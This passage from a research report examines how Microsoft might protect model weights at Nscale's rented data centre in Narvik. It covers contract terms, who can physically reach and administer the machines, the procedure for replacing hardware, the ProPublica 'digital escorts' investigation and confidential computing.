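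IREN disclosed less about how its contract can end. It is delivering capacity in stages, and Microsoft pays 20 per cent of the price of each stage in advance. IREN credits this money against Microsoft's bills after the second year, according to TechInformed. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reports that IREN handed over the first 50 MW in August 2026. Nvidia had already tested the installation and given it a quality rating. It is unclear whether Microsoft's own acceptance procedure included these tests.

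CoreWeave has worked with Microsoft for longer. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure companies, dates their master services agreement to February 2023. Microsoft supplied about 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to 金融界. CoreWeave sells access to its cloud platform on take-or-pay terms, so customers pay for the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. The platform includes CoreWeave's own software for managing the machines, but it is uncertain how much of it Microsoft uses.

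| Term | Nebius | IREN | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Microsoft rents | Dedicated GPU capacity | Access to GB300 GPUs | Access to a cloud platform |
| Who buys the machines | Nebius, partly with Microsoft's payments | IREN, from Dell | Probably CoreWeave |
| Payment in advance | About 40 per cent of the maximum price | 20 per cent of each stage | Unclear |
| Payment for unused capacity | Yes | Unclear | Yes, under its usual terms |
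| Grounds for termination | Late delivery, poor service, serious breach, insolvency | Unclear | Unclear |
| Control of software | Unclear | Unclear | CoreWeave offers its own; Microsoft's terms unclear |
| Access to the site | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Right to audit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### How much of this applies to Nscale?

The landlord probably owns the machines at Narvik too. Microsoft signed the Nebius, IREN and original Nscale contracts within about two months of each other, during the same rush for capacity. In each case the landlord raises money, buys GPUs and delivers them in stages. The estimated price at Narvik closely fits this pattern.

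Microsoft probably also has a right to leave after a long delay. It insisted on this right with Nebius and would be unlikely to accept an open-ended wait from Nscale, especially at sites without finished buildings. A clause that let Microsoft cancel one stage or one site would also explain how it left Loughton while keeping Narvik.

The timing at Loughton does not quite match the Nebius terms, however, because Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal in October 2026, several months before the GPUs were due. Microsoft may have had a right to leave once a delay became certain, or the two companies may have negotiated an exit. If Nscale's other contracts contain similar rights, Microsoft could also leave Narvik should the remaining machines arrive very late.

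Other terms are harder to infer from the New Jersey and Texas contracts, because Microsoft negotiated each contract separately and the Narvik site is in Norway, with a different legal system and different owners and contractors. The size of an advance payment in New Jersey or Texas is therefore a poor guide to what Microsoft paid Nscale. The comparison is also little help with software control, site access and audit, the terms that matter most for model weights.

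Microsoft's standard supplier terms hint at what it might want from Nscale. They define a security incident to include unauthorised access to Microsoft's confidential information while a supplier or subcontractor is handling it. A weakness in the supplier's security systems can also count, even if nobody has exploited it. Under that definition, the theft of private weights by a contractor at Narvik would be an incident, and a serious flaw in the software Nscale uses to manage the machines might be one too.

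There is no evidence that these terms govern the Nscale agreements. Microsoft more likely negotiated a separate security schedule for contracts of this size. A definition would also be of limited use without the clauses setting out what the supplier must do to prevent incidents and how quickly it must report them.

### Bare metal or a managed cloud?

Nscale offers both machines and managed computing services. In a profile for a trade event, it lists bare-metal machines and virtual ones, which are software-defined shares of a physical machine. It also sells managed versions of Kubernetes and Slurm, two programs that distribute work across a cluster, and a service for running AI models. A smaller customer might buy these services to avoid hiring specialists.

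Microsoft has less reason to rent a managed cloud. It already has the engineers and software to run a very large cloud, and Nscale said that the GPUs at Loughton would power Azure services. Microsoft could connect the machines to Azure more easily if it could install its own operating system and management software. A managed cloud would place Nscale's software between Azure and the hardware and give Nscale's administrators more access to whatever Microsoft ran there.

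A neocloud can rent out whole machines under what it calls a services contract. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, for example, is subtitled "Bare Metal Environment". Its agreement with Meta has the same main title without the subtitle. The frequent use of "services" in these contracts is therefore not evidence against bare metal.

CoreWeave removed confidential passages from the public copies of both contracts. Nscale could do the same with its Microsoft agreements, so even a published contract might not show who holds the administrator passwords or who may enter the halls.

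## Who can physically reach the machines?

Nscale's technicians will almost certainly handle the machines Microsoft uses at Narvik, and people from several other companies will work near those machines. Nscale is recruiting engineers for the site, and Nordscale, its joint venture with Nordkraft, will run the building. It is unclear whether Microsoft has its own staff there. The strict rules Microsoft publishes for its own data centres do not fit a site where the landlord owns and repairs the machines.

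Someone standing at a rack can remove a drive, attach a device or swap a component. Network defences do little to stop this.

### Who works at Narvik?

Nscale has advertised for engineers to work shifts at Narvik. *Infrastructure Operations Engineer (Narvik)* lists duties that include installing and upgrading equipment and keeping the power, cooling and network running. *Infrastructure Operations Operator (Sauda)*, an advert for Nscale's site at Sauda in south-western Norway, is more explicit about repairs. The duties there include replacing broken hardware and arranging replacements with suppliers. Operators may also spend about a quarter of their time at other Nscale sites, which could include Narvik.

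Nscale (2026) announced in July that it owns 51 per cent of Nordscale and Nordkraft owns the rest. Nordscale is hiring mechanical and technical staff, and plans to use outside companies for cleaning, catering, logistics, maintenance and specialist technical work. Cleaners have no reason to open a rack, but cooling technicians may have to, because the GB300 NVL72 is liquid-cooled and its pipes run into the rack and through the trays that hold the GPUs.

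Guards decide who can reach the racks. At Glomfjord, the security company Securitas supplies the guards, and an Nscale manager oversees reception, visitors and patrols, according to Nscale's *Site Security Manager*. Nscale may have made the same arrangement at Narvik, but it could also have hired a different company or left security to Nordscale.

Construction workers will probably share the campus with working machines for some time. *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, listed the site as under construction in late August, and Nscale is due to add the Rubin GPUs in 2027. Nscale has advertised for managers to supervise the contractors. The *Health & Safety Manager (Client Side, Site-Wide HSE)* job covers safety across the whole site, and the *Mechanical Project Manager* job covers the cooling equipment and pipework.

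Dell and Nvidia engineers would have reason to visit when a new cluster starts up, or when a fault is too difficult for Nscale's staff. Microsoft's employees might visit to accept new machines, inspect the site's security or supervise repairs. Nscale has advertised for a *Senior Security Technical Program Manager* to work with customers' security teams on new data centres, so visits from Microsoft are likely. It is unclear whether Dell, Nvidia or Microsoft has staff based at Narvik.

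| Group | Reason to be near the racks | Would they open one? | At Narvik? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale's engineers | Installation, monitoring and repair | Yes | Nscale is recruiting them |
| Nordscale's staff | Power and cooling | Occasionally, for example after a leak | Nordscale is recruiting them |
| Guards | Entry checks and patrols | No | Almost certainly, but their employer is unclear |
| Construction contractors | Building and fitting out the halls | Rarely | Yes, during construction |
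| Cleaners and other service companies | Routine work in the building | No | Nordscale plans to use them |
| Dell and Nvidia engineers | New clusters and difficult faults | Yes | Unclear |
| Microsoft's staff | Inspection, acceptance and supervision | Possibly | Unclear |

### Microsoft's rules for its own data centres

Microsoft admits people to its data centres only if they have an approved business need, and only for a limited time. Everyone passes a biometric check inside the building. To enter the floor where the servers are, people need separate approval and a full-body metal scan, and guards scan them again on the way out. Every quarter, managers review the list of people with access.

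Visitors sign a non-disclosure agreement and stay with an escort throughout, either a Microsoft employee or someone the data centre's management has approved. Cameras cover the front and back of every rack, and Microsoft keeps the recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise. They would help investigate a theft only if someone noticed it before the recordings were deleted, and a thief who copied a drive and put it back might leave no sign except the footage.

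Microsoft's published rules on phones are looser than its metal scans suggest. It says that only approved devices may enter the floor, but its equipment rules appear to let visitors carry phones and laptops into the server rooms. Visitors may use these devices only for emergency calls and notes, and may not take photographs or plug a phone into a machine. Letting visitors carry them in would break RAND's SL4 ban on devices near the weights, and escorting only visitors falls short of the supervision RAND lists for SL5. Microsoft may apply stricter rules where it keeps its most valuable models.

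Microsoft also tries to prevent the people who handle the hardware from reading the data on it. Its technicians may handle storage drives, but Microsoft encrypts the data and does not give them the keys. Microsoft lists data centre engineers, who carry out repairs and escort some other workers, among the staff roles with no access to customer data.

When a drive reaches the end of its life, Microsoft erases or destroys it using methods from NIST SP 800-88, the US government's guidance on wiping storage. Two data centre staff must supervise any drive that leaves the secure area, and some equipment must be destroyed on site. A drive that fails earlier may go back to its manufacturer, but Microsoft says it securely erases or destroys the drive first.

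### Do the rules apply in someone else's building?

Microsoft's description of its layers of protection covers only data centres "physically managed by Microsoft", but Azure also runs on "third-party managed" data centres, according to a statement by Microsoft in SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026). That document reports a check of Azure against a European data protection code, but SCOPE Europe did not assess this statement. On its page about staff roles, Microsoft simply states that it manages the data centres, so its general descriptions are a poor guide to any particular site.

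Microsoft seems to have a rule for sites where it rents space. The software company SymphonyAI, in a description of Azure's security that appears to repeat Microsoft's own text, says that a hosting provider's staff cannot sign in to Azure systems or enter the room and cages where Azure keeps its machines. Periodic reviews check that the buildings meet Azure's requirements.

This rule works well for colocation, because the landlord can look after the building without touching the tenant's servers. It would be awkward at Narvik, where Nscale probably owns the machines. If Microsoft kept Nscale's technicians out of the halls, it would have to repair Nscale's hardware with its own staff or hire someone else. More likely, and in line with Aker and Nscale's competition filing, approved Nscale technicians maintain the machines under conditions set by Microsoft.

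Microsoft's ordinary rules allow contractors to hold access badges if they have a continuing business need, so an Nscale engineer would not necessarily count as a visitor who needs an escort. Nscale could therefore follow most of Microsoft's access procedures while employing the people who open the racks.

### How Azure's audits treat a landlord

Microsoft pays outside auditors to test Azure's controls and shares their findings with customers in System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. Microsoft lists eight physical controls that the auditors test, including those for access, camera monitoring and incident response.

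Deloitte examined Azure for Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report*, which covers the year to September 2024. It gave a favourable overall opinion and recorded three exceptions in its tests. Microsoft's description of Azure in the report mentions third-party managed data centres, yet the entry for "subservice providers" is "N/A". A subservice provider is an outside company whose controls the audited company relies on. Auditors can test those controls or leave them out and tell readers to look elsewhere.

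"N/A" most naturally means that Microsoft takes responsibility for the physical controls at every site the audit covers, whoever manages the building. This would work less well with Nscale than with a landlord whose staff stay outside a locked room, because Microsoft would be relying on Nscale's technicians to follow the rules inside the hall.

The audit ended a year before Microsoft signed for Narvik, so it cannot show how Microsoft treats Nscale. A later report could include Norway without covering Narvik, because the 2024 report already covers Azure's Norway East and Norway West regions, and a region can contain several buildings. A customer would have to ask Microsoft whether the auditors had included the Narvik halls and tested their controls.

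Microsoft was using other companies' sites long before the neoclouds became important. Its *Azure Azure Government SOC 3 Report* (2020), which covers the year to March 2018, has the same wording about third-party managed data centres. That wording probably referred mostly to rented space for Microsoft's own servers, so it is weak evidence about a site where the landlord owns the GPUs.

### What Nscale says about its own controls

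The most detailed public list of Nscale's controls is in *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud*, a listing on the British government's marketplace for cloud services. Through it, the IT company Computacenter resells Nscale's computing to public bodies. The listing does not describe Microsoft's agreement or the Narvik site.

| Subject | What Computacenter lists for the resold service |
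|---|---|
| Security management | Certified, with ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control list named as standards |
| Data centre security | Complies with a recognised standard |
| Staff vetting | Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance |
| Stored data | Encryption of all physical media |
| Disposal | Erasing the keys, overwriting the data or destroying the hardware |
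| Security testing | At least once a year |

The entry on vetting does not show whether Nscale's technicians hold the clearance or only Computacenter's staff do, or how many people have it. British clearance for a British government service is also no evidence that Nscale vets its Norwegian technicians, Nordscale's staff or visiting contractors to the same level.

The entries on disposal are more relevant to Narvik, because Nscale probably uses similar methods at all its sites. If so, its methods resemble Microsoft's, but it is still unclear who carries out the disposal and who checks it.

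Nscale's job adverts name more standards. *Senior Manager, Data Center Security* requires the manager to keep every owned or colocated site in line with ISO 27001, the data centre standard ISO 22237, SOC 2 and customers' own requirements, among others. *Senior Information Security Manager* has an overlapping list that adds ISO 22301, which covers keeping a business running through a disruption. The adverts show which standards Nscale is working towards, but they do not show that Narvik is certified to any of them.

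Nscale's security organisation also still seems to be growing to match its contracts. In June 2026 it advertised for a *Physical Security Policy & Contracts Manager* to be responsible for its worldwide physical security policy and turn contractual obligations into standards for each site. A separate post, *Data Center Security Assurance Manager*, involves comparing customers' contractual requirements with the controls at each site, including those for cameras, visitors and escorts, and supporting customers' audits.

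These posts are the best evidence that Nscale's customers set physical security rules by contract. Microsoft very probably does so too, though its rules for Narvik may differ from those it publishes.

### Replacing a failed GPU tray

A GB300 NVL72 has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors. If one GPU fails for good, a technician normally takes out the whole tray, including its three working GPUs. Azure's usual practice and Nscale's adverts suggest roughly this sequence at Narvik:

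1. **Monitoring software detects the fault.** Microsoft's software would probably notice first if Microsoft runs the operating system. Nscale may receive its own alert from the hardware.
2. **Microsoft drains the work.** Azure's management software normally restarts work on healthy servers when one fails. A large model may be spread over many GPUs, so the loss of one can stop an entire copy of the model. Microsoft would then send users' requests to another copy.
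3. **Engineers try a remote repair.** They reset the GPU, restart the server or reinstall its software. If this works, nobody has to go to the rack.
4. **Microsoft asks Nscale to replace the tray.** Nscale's operator on shift receives a ticket and finds a spare. Before anyone touches the hardware, Microsoft should confirm that the tray is empty of work.
5. **A technician opens the rack.** The technician shuts down the tray, slides it out and disconnects it from the power, network and cooling. This is most likely an Nscale employee, perhaps with someone from Microsoft watching. Fluidstack, another neocloud, gives tray swaps to entry-level staff, according to Duke Capital Partners' *L1 Data Center Technician*.
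6. **Someone deals with the drives.** GPU memory loses its contents without power, but a storage drive in the tray does not. Under Microsoft's rules, staff would erase or destroy a failed drive before sending it to the manufacturer. At Narvik, Microsoft could also require Nscale to keep every drive on site.
7. **The failed tray goes for repair.** It probably goes to Dell or Nvidia, or to a store of parts at Narvik until one of them collects it.
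8. **The new tray goes into service.** Nscale checks that it works, and Microsoft installs its software and runs its own tests before loading a model. Microsoft inspects the firmware of parts that arrive at its own data centres, and it would have good reason to want the same check here.

The sixth and eighth steps matter most for the security of the weights. An unerased drive could carry a copy out of the building, although encryption would make it useless to someone without the key. A replacement tray could bring in altered firmware. In both cases Microsoft needs either its own people at the site or reliable evidence of what Nscale's people did.

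The need for fast repairs makes close supervision harder. For the resold British service, Computacenter aims to resolve the most serious incidents within four hours. If Microsoft has agreed a similar target with Nscale, an escort could not fly in from Oslo for each repair. Microsoft would have to keep someone near the site, approve an escort from another company or trust Nscale's technician to work alone.

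### How often would this happen?

Meta's experience training Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how often the GPUs at Narvik will fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta attributed about 59 per cent of them to GPU problems, which is about 246 GPU faults, or between four and five a day. At the same rate, 52,000 GPUs would have about 14 faults a day, or roughly 5,300 a year.

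Many of these faults would not need a technician. Meta wrote that its staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions. But that count is about restarting the training job, and some of the faulty machines probably still needed repair afterwards.

| Share of GPU faults that need a new tray | Tray replacements at 52,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
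| One in ten | About 10 a week |
| Half | About 50 a week |

The shares in the table are assumptions. At the higher share, Nscale would make enough replacements in a year to change a fifth of the site's 13,000 trays.

The true number could fall outside this range. The H100 is an older chip in a different kind of server, and Meta was training a model, which loads the GPUs differently from serving one. New equipment also tends to fail more often in its first months. The estimate leaves out failed cables, power supplies, network switches and cooling parts, and repairing these brings more people to the racks.

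Even at the low end, somebody would open a rack more than once a day on average. A technician carrying a tray would be a routine sight, so guards would need a way to match each visit to a genuine repair. Microsoft's rules for its own sites require a ticket authorising every component that enters or leaves.

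## Who holds administrator rights over the machines?

Microsoft probably holds administrator rights over the operating system, the Azure software and the encryption keys at Narvik, which give the most direct access to a model's weights. Nscale probably keeps some control of the management controllers, firmware and network, because it owns the machines and has to repair them. No published document confirms this division. If it is right, Nscale's administrators could not normally read the weights, but they could change the machines on which Microsoft loads them.

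### Six kinds of administrator power

An administrator has permission to change how a computer works as well as to use it. On a home computer, one account usually has all of these permissions. In a large data centre, companies divide them among many people, so someone may hold one permission without the others.

The administrator of a server's management controller can start, stop and reinstall the server, read its error records and watch its start-up messages. The controller does not normally show the weights in memory, but whoever chooses the software that the server starts with can also choose who controls it afterwards.

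The processors, GPUs, network cards, drives and management controllers in a rack all contain firmware. Nvidia and other manufacturers write and digitally sign it, and the hardware should refuse an update without a valid signature. An administrator who installs updates therefore cannot normally introduce their own code, but does decide which version runs and when. A careless administrator could leave a known flaw in place for months, in a layer that the operating system cannot easily inspect.

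Switches carry data between GPUs, between racks, and to storage and the outside world. Their administrator decides which machines can communicate, and can usually copy traffic to another machine to diagnose a fault. Anyone who receives the copy can read it unless the sender encrypted it. Encryption is harder to add at the speeds these networks reach. Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* gives 800 gigabits per second for each GPU's connection beyond the rack, and a total of 130 terabytes per second inside it.

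An operating system administrator can read the files on a machine and normally the memory of its programs. Cloud companies often also install a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor's administrator can normally read the files and memory of all those virtual machines.

Azure's control plane determines which machines run which software and which accounts may use those machines. Its administrators might never sign in to an individual server, but they can send one instruction to thousands of servers. A mistake or a stolen account would therefore do more damage in the control plane than on a single machine.

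The administrator of the encryption keys decides which people and machines may decrypt the weights. Reading the weights requires both the key and a copy of the encrypted file, so a careful company gives them to different people.

Companies can also limit any of these powers by time and purpose. An engineer might receive access to one server for an hour, for one repair, with each command recorded. Microsoft told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that it has an internal review called Lockbox that checks whether a request for access is safe.

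### Bare metal compared with Nscale's cluster software

The table compares the two most plausible arrangements at Narvik. In one, Nscale supplies bare metal and Microsoft installs everything above it. In the other, Nscale also runs the software that manages the cluster.

| Power | Nscale supplies bare metal | Nscale also runs the cluster software |
|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Nscale, perhaps shared with Microsoft | Nscale |
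| Firmware updates | Nscale, perhaps with Microsoft's approval | Nscale |
| Rack and network switches | Usually Nscale, but Microsoft could take them over | Nscale |
| Operating system | Microsoft | Nscale, or both companies |
| Control plane | Azure, once Nscale has handed the machines over | Azure, on top of Nscale's own |
| Keys to the weights | Microsoft | Microsoft, but Nscale's administrators could probably reach the unlocked weights |

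Microsoft could keep every key in either arrangement, but if Nscale administered the operating system, its staff could normally read the weights once Microsoft's software had decrypted them (last row).

Microsoft is more likely to use bare metal. Nscale offers bare-metal clusters to customers with advanced requirements and supplies them without Kubernetes or other preinstalled software, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Microsoft fits that description well because it has its own cloud software.

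The way Azure already sells GB300 capacity is also consistent with a bare-metal arrangement. According to Buck, Azure offers these racks as virtual machines in its own data centres. If Microsoft wants to sell the same product from Narvik, it needs its own hypervisor, or equivalent software, on the machines. Installing this under or alongside a system that Nscale managed would be awkward.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Neocloud provider Iren secures US$9.7bn AI cloud deal with Microsoft* (w.media) quotes a Microsoft executive praising IREN for operating "a fully integrated AI cloud, from data centres to GPU stack". He may have been describing IREN's business in general, and "stack" could mean hardware, so the quote is a weak clue even about IREN.

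Nscale has also been adding software to its business, and it agreed to buy Anyscale, according to *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026). Anyscale's main product helps developers spread AI work across many machines. The product would be most useful to customers who want a finished platform, and Microsoft could rent Nscale's machines without using it.

### What would Nscale keep for repairs?

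A bare-metal provider normally keeps control of, or at least access to, the management controllers so it can repair machines and wipe them between tenants. It usually also installs firmware and runs the switches, since one wrong setting on a shared network can affect several customers.

Nscale follows this pattern in the public-sector service that Computacenter resells. Computacenter writes that customers can choose bare metal but cannot change the firmware, the physical hardware or the low-level network. Nscale also keeps control of the storage system's internals, the security appliances and OpenStack, the open-source cloud software the service runs on.

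According to the same entry, Nscale's staff have only the permissions that their roles require, and Nscale reviews these permissions regularly. Nscale logs every action taken in the management systems. Customers have real-time access to records of Nscale's actions, and these records go back at least 12 months.

These are sensible controls, but they come from a sales listing, and independent reviewers have not been able to check how well Nscale's platform works. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU cloud companies by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that they could not get access to any GPUs on the platform, either from Nscale or through its partners.

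Microsoft could have negotiated more control than a British public body gets. Nscale's usual reason for running the network itself is to protect neighbouring customers. That reason is weaker at Narvik, where Microsoft seems to have taken nearly the whole campus and may have no neighbours. Microsoft also has the staff to run its own switches and test its own firmware.

Access to the management controllers is harder to divide. If Microsoft shut Nscale out completely, Nscale's technicians would have trouble diagnosing a dead server. Microsoft could compromise by controlling them while a machine is in service and giving Nscale access only after removing the machine from use. Nscale would then have little opportunity to alter a server that held weights, though Microsoft would still have to check the server when it came back. It is unclear whether the two companies have agreed anything like this.

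### The path from storage to GPU memory

A model's weights pass through several places before a GPU can use them. The table covers bare-metal machines run with normal good practice and without confidential computing. It excludes people with physical access to the hardware.

| Place | Are the weights readable? | Which administrator could read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's central storage | Only with the key | A Microsoft storage administrator who also had the key |
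| Connection to Narvik | Only with the key to the connection | Normally none, because network administrators see encrypted traffic |
| Storage at Narvik | Only with the key | A storage administrator who also had the key |
| Main memory of a server | Yes, once the server has unlocked them | Microsoft's operating system or hypervisor administrators |
| Network between servers | Yes, if one server sends unencrypted weights to another | Administrators of the switches, who may work for Nscale |
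| GPU memory | Yes | Microsoft's operating system or hypervisor administrators |

The risk to weights stored at Narvik depends on where they are decrypted. If the server decrypts them, the storage system never holds a readable copy. If the storage system decrypts them first, its administrators could read them, and the weights would need separate protection on their way to the server. Many disks encrypt their contents automatically, which protects the data if a disk is stolen but not from an administrator using the disk normally.

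Computacenter says the resold service can back up trained models and their weights, and the customer chooses what to back up and how often. Using it would put an extra copy of Microsoft's weights on a system that Nscale administers, but Microsoft has its own storage and little reason to use such a service for private weights.

At 800 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take ten seconds to arrive, although storage systems may deliver it more slowly. Its weights then remain readable in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, which could be weeks. Microsoft therefore has to protect the machines throughout that time.

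Copying the whole model does not require access to many machines either. Buck puts the fast memory in a GB300 rack at 37 terabytes, counting both CPU and GPU memory. A one-terabyte model would take up less than 3 per cent of that. Each of the rack's 18 trays averages about two terabytes, so one tray could hold the model. Operators often spread a model across more GPUs to make it faster, and an administrator of a single tray would then see only part of it. But spreading the model offers limited protection, because most administrators have rights over many machines.

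The table omits administrators of management controllers and firmware because their tools do not normally display the weights. However, these administrators can change a machine before Microsoft uses it. So before releasing a key, Microsoft needs some assurance that the machine is in the expected condition, and attestation is the usual way to get it.

### Azure's own machines and racks from Dell

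Microsoft has designed several security and networking parts for the servers in its own data centres. Its Azure Integrated HSM is a chip that stores encryption keys and uses them internally, so the keys don't have to pass through the server's main memory. In November 2024 Microsoft said it would put one in every new server in its data centres from 2025. Its Cerberus design checks a machine's firmware before letting the machine start.

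Another system, Azure Boost, moves network and storage work from a server's main processors to separate cards. Microsoft's software on the cards can control what enters and leaves the server, even if a customer has taken over the operating system. On rented machines, such a card could also reduce Microsoft's dependence on the landlord's switches by encrypting data before sending it.

These parts would give Microsoft more control at Narvik, but the weights would still sit unencrypted in ordinary GPU memory after the server had unlocked them with a key protected by the security chip. A firmware check is also only as trustworthy as the list of approved versions and the people who maintain it.

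Dell probably supplies Nscale's machines. Unless Microsoft asked for changes, a Dell rack would normally come with Dell's management tools, Nvidia's network cards and both manufacturers' firmware checks. These may be as strong as Microsoft's, but Microsoft would have to learn how they work, connect them to Azure's systems and rely on other companies for urgent fixes.

It is unclear whether Microsoft requires its own components at neocloud sites. It could require them without building the racks, because manufacturers often fit parts that a large customer specifies. According to Buck, Microsoft changed a good deal in its own GB300 cluster, including the cooling, power distribution, storage and management software. That cluster had 4,608 GPUs in 64 racks. Microsoft was in a hurry at Narvik, and the original order there is more than eleven times as large, so even a small change to each rack would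 mean a lot of work for Dell.

Microsoft may have accepted standard racks to get them sooner and added protection through software, or it may have insisted on its own network cards so that Narvik would work like any other part of Azure. A parts list for the Narvik racks would show which it chose, but neither Microsoft nor Nscale has published one.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

A contract can name the company that holds each administrator right, but the person with the account may be following someone else's instructions. Microsoft used such a system for nearly a decade to maintain cloud computers for the US Defense Department, as *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, a ProPublica investigation, reported in July 2025 (Dudley and Burke, 2025).

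The Defense Department required anyone who handled its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. Many of Microsoft's engineers lived in India, China and Europe, and did not qualify. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances hired through staffing companies.

An engineer abroad would describe a job, such as updating a firewall or examining logs, and send the commands. The escort then copied and pasted them into the government system, according to ProPublica's summary of the investigation. Only the escort had an account on the system, so the engineer formally had no access but in practice decided what the system would do.

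Many escorts could not judge the commands they were entering. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not notice a harmful script with a harmless name.

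Microsoft said that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that the escorts received training. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the escort arrangement, said that audit logs and other safeguards left very little risk. Logs help only if someone with the right expertise reads them, and a log may record a harmful command only after it has run. ProPublica described an opening for Chinese spies but did not report that anyone had used it.

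Microsoft changed the arrangement within days. On 18 July it announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud, ProPublica reported. The announcement did not rule out escorted engineers in other countries.

The US government then tightened its own rules:

- **August 2025:** Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme, according to ProPublica. It is unclear what they found.
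- **September 2025:** The department banned suppliers from using staff in China on its systems. It also required technically qualified escorts and a record of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported.
- **December 2025:** A new law barred anyone in China and other adversarial countries from access to the Pentagon's cloud systems, as Dudley and Burke (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*.

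According to ProPublica, Microsoft's use of escorts extended beyond one military contract to a separate cloud for less sensitive government work. That cloud's users included parts of the Justice Department.

The investigation also raised questions about what Microsoft tells its customers. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort system to the government, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a separate case in which US reviewers complained in 2024 that Microsoft had not fully explained how another government cloud product protected data as it moved between servers. The reviewers approved the product anyway. Even a government with its own security experts struggled to get an answer, though the missing documentation is not evidence that the data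 was exposed.

There is no evidence that Microsoft or Nscale uses digital escorts at Narvik. A similar gap could still appear there during a difficult repair, if a Dell or Nvidia specialist in another country sent commands for an Nscale engineer to run and the engineer did not fully understand them. Microsoft is better placed than the Pentagon was to spot a problem, because it knows the technology well. But it would need a contractual right to see the commands, or at least to check the machine afterwards.

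### Do Microsoft's European promises cover Narvik?

In June 2025, a month before the escort investigation appeared, Microsoft announced Data Guardian, a system for its European cloud. Staff living in Europe would approve every remote connection by a Microsoft engineer to the systems that store and process customers' data there, and would monitor each connection as it happened. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* (2025) says the connections would also be recorded in a log that reveals any later alteration. Some customers can register with Microsoft to see the logs.

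Data Guardian still allows engineers outside Europe to work on European systems under supervision. Like the escort programme, it is therefore weak when the supervisor does not understand what the engineer is doing. Microsoft has not given enough detail to show how much expertise its European supervisors have, or how often they refuse a request.

Data Guardian covers Norway. Microsoft defines Europe for data storage as the EU and the European Free Trade Association, to which Norway belongs, and applies the Data Guardian commitment to Azure and its other commercial cloud services. An Azure service running at Narvik should therefore meet the geographic requirement.

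Site ownership makes this less certain. Microsoft says the Sovereign Public Cloud, which includes Data Guardian, runs in "Microsoft-operated datacenters". Nscale operates the building at Narvik, but Microsoft may count a data centre as Microsoft-operated if it runs the cloud software inside. Microsoft has not published a list showing whether Narvik qualifies.

Even if Narvik is covered, the promise applies only to Microsoft's own employees and does not cover an Nscale administrator who connects to a management controller or a switch. Computacenter says that Nscale's specialist support for the resold service is in the UK, which is outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. If the same team supports Narvik, some of the site's remote administrators could be outside the area Microsoft promises its European customers.

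The promise also concerns customers' data, whereas the weights of a model that Azure sells belong to Microsoft or the developer. The weights might still be protected, because the machines that process a European customer's questions also have to hold the weights, and a supervisor who checked each connection to those machines would protect both. If Microsoft used part of Narvik only for its own work, or for customers outside Europe, it might not apply Data Guardian to those machines.

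## Can encryption keep the weights from the landlord?

Encryption could keep the weights from Nscale's administrators, but it is less reliable against people who can physically handle the machines. The encryption would have to be part of confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is working on it. Nvidia's Rubin systems support this across a whole rack, and Nscale is due to install Rubin GPUs at Narvik in 2027. The GB300 racks that Microsoft ordered first probably do not. There is no public evidence that Microsoft protects weights this way at any rented site.

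### Storage, transit and use

Microsoft can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit and keep the keys, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The tenant has to give the machine the key, so a landlord that runs the machine doesn't need to steal it. Physical access can be enough too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that in ordinary serving, someone at the machine can read the weights in the server's memory and on the connections between its chips.

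Confidential computing creates a protected area inside the machine, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this area's memory with keys that the software outside never receives, detects attempts to alter the contents, and signs a record of the software that started there. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The protection could not be extended to GPUs until 2023, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

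Sources differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, says that encryption covers the processor's memory, the link from processor to GPU and the links between GPUs, but not the GPU's cores or memory. Tinfoil's account is more specific and probably right. A GPU's memory sits in the same package as its cores, so the hardware can block outside requests to read it, and tapping it physically would be very difficult.

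### How a protected machine gets the key

The details vary between products, but a start-up at a rented site would go roughly like this:

1. Microsoft sends encrypted weights to the site and keeps the key somewhere else.
2. Software on the host machine checks the processor's protection, the firmware and other settings, and switches the GPUs into confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* puts these checks before the protected machine starts.
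3. The protected machine starts, and the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
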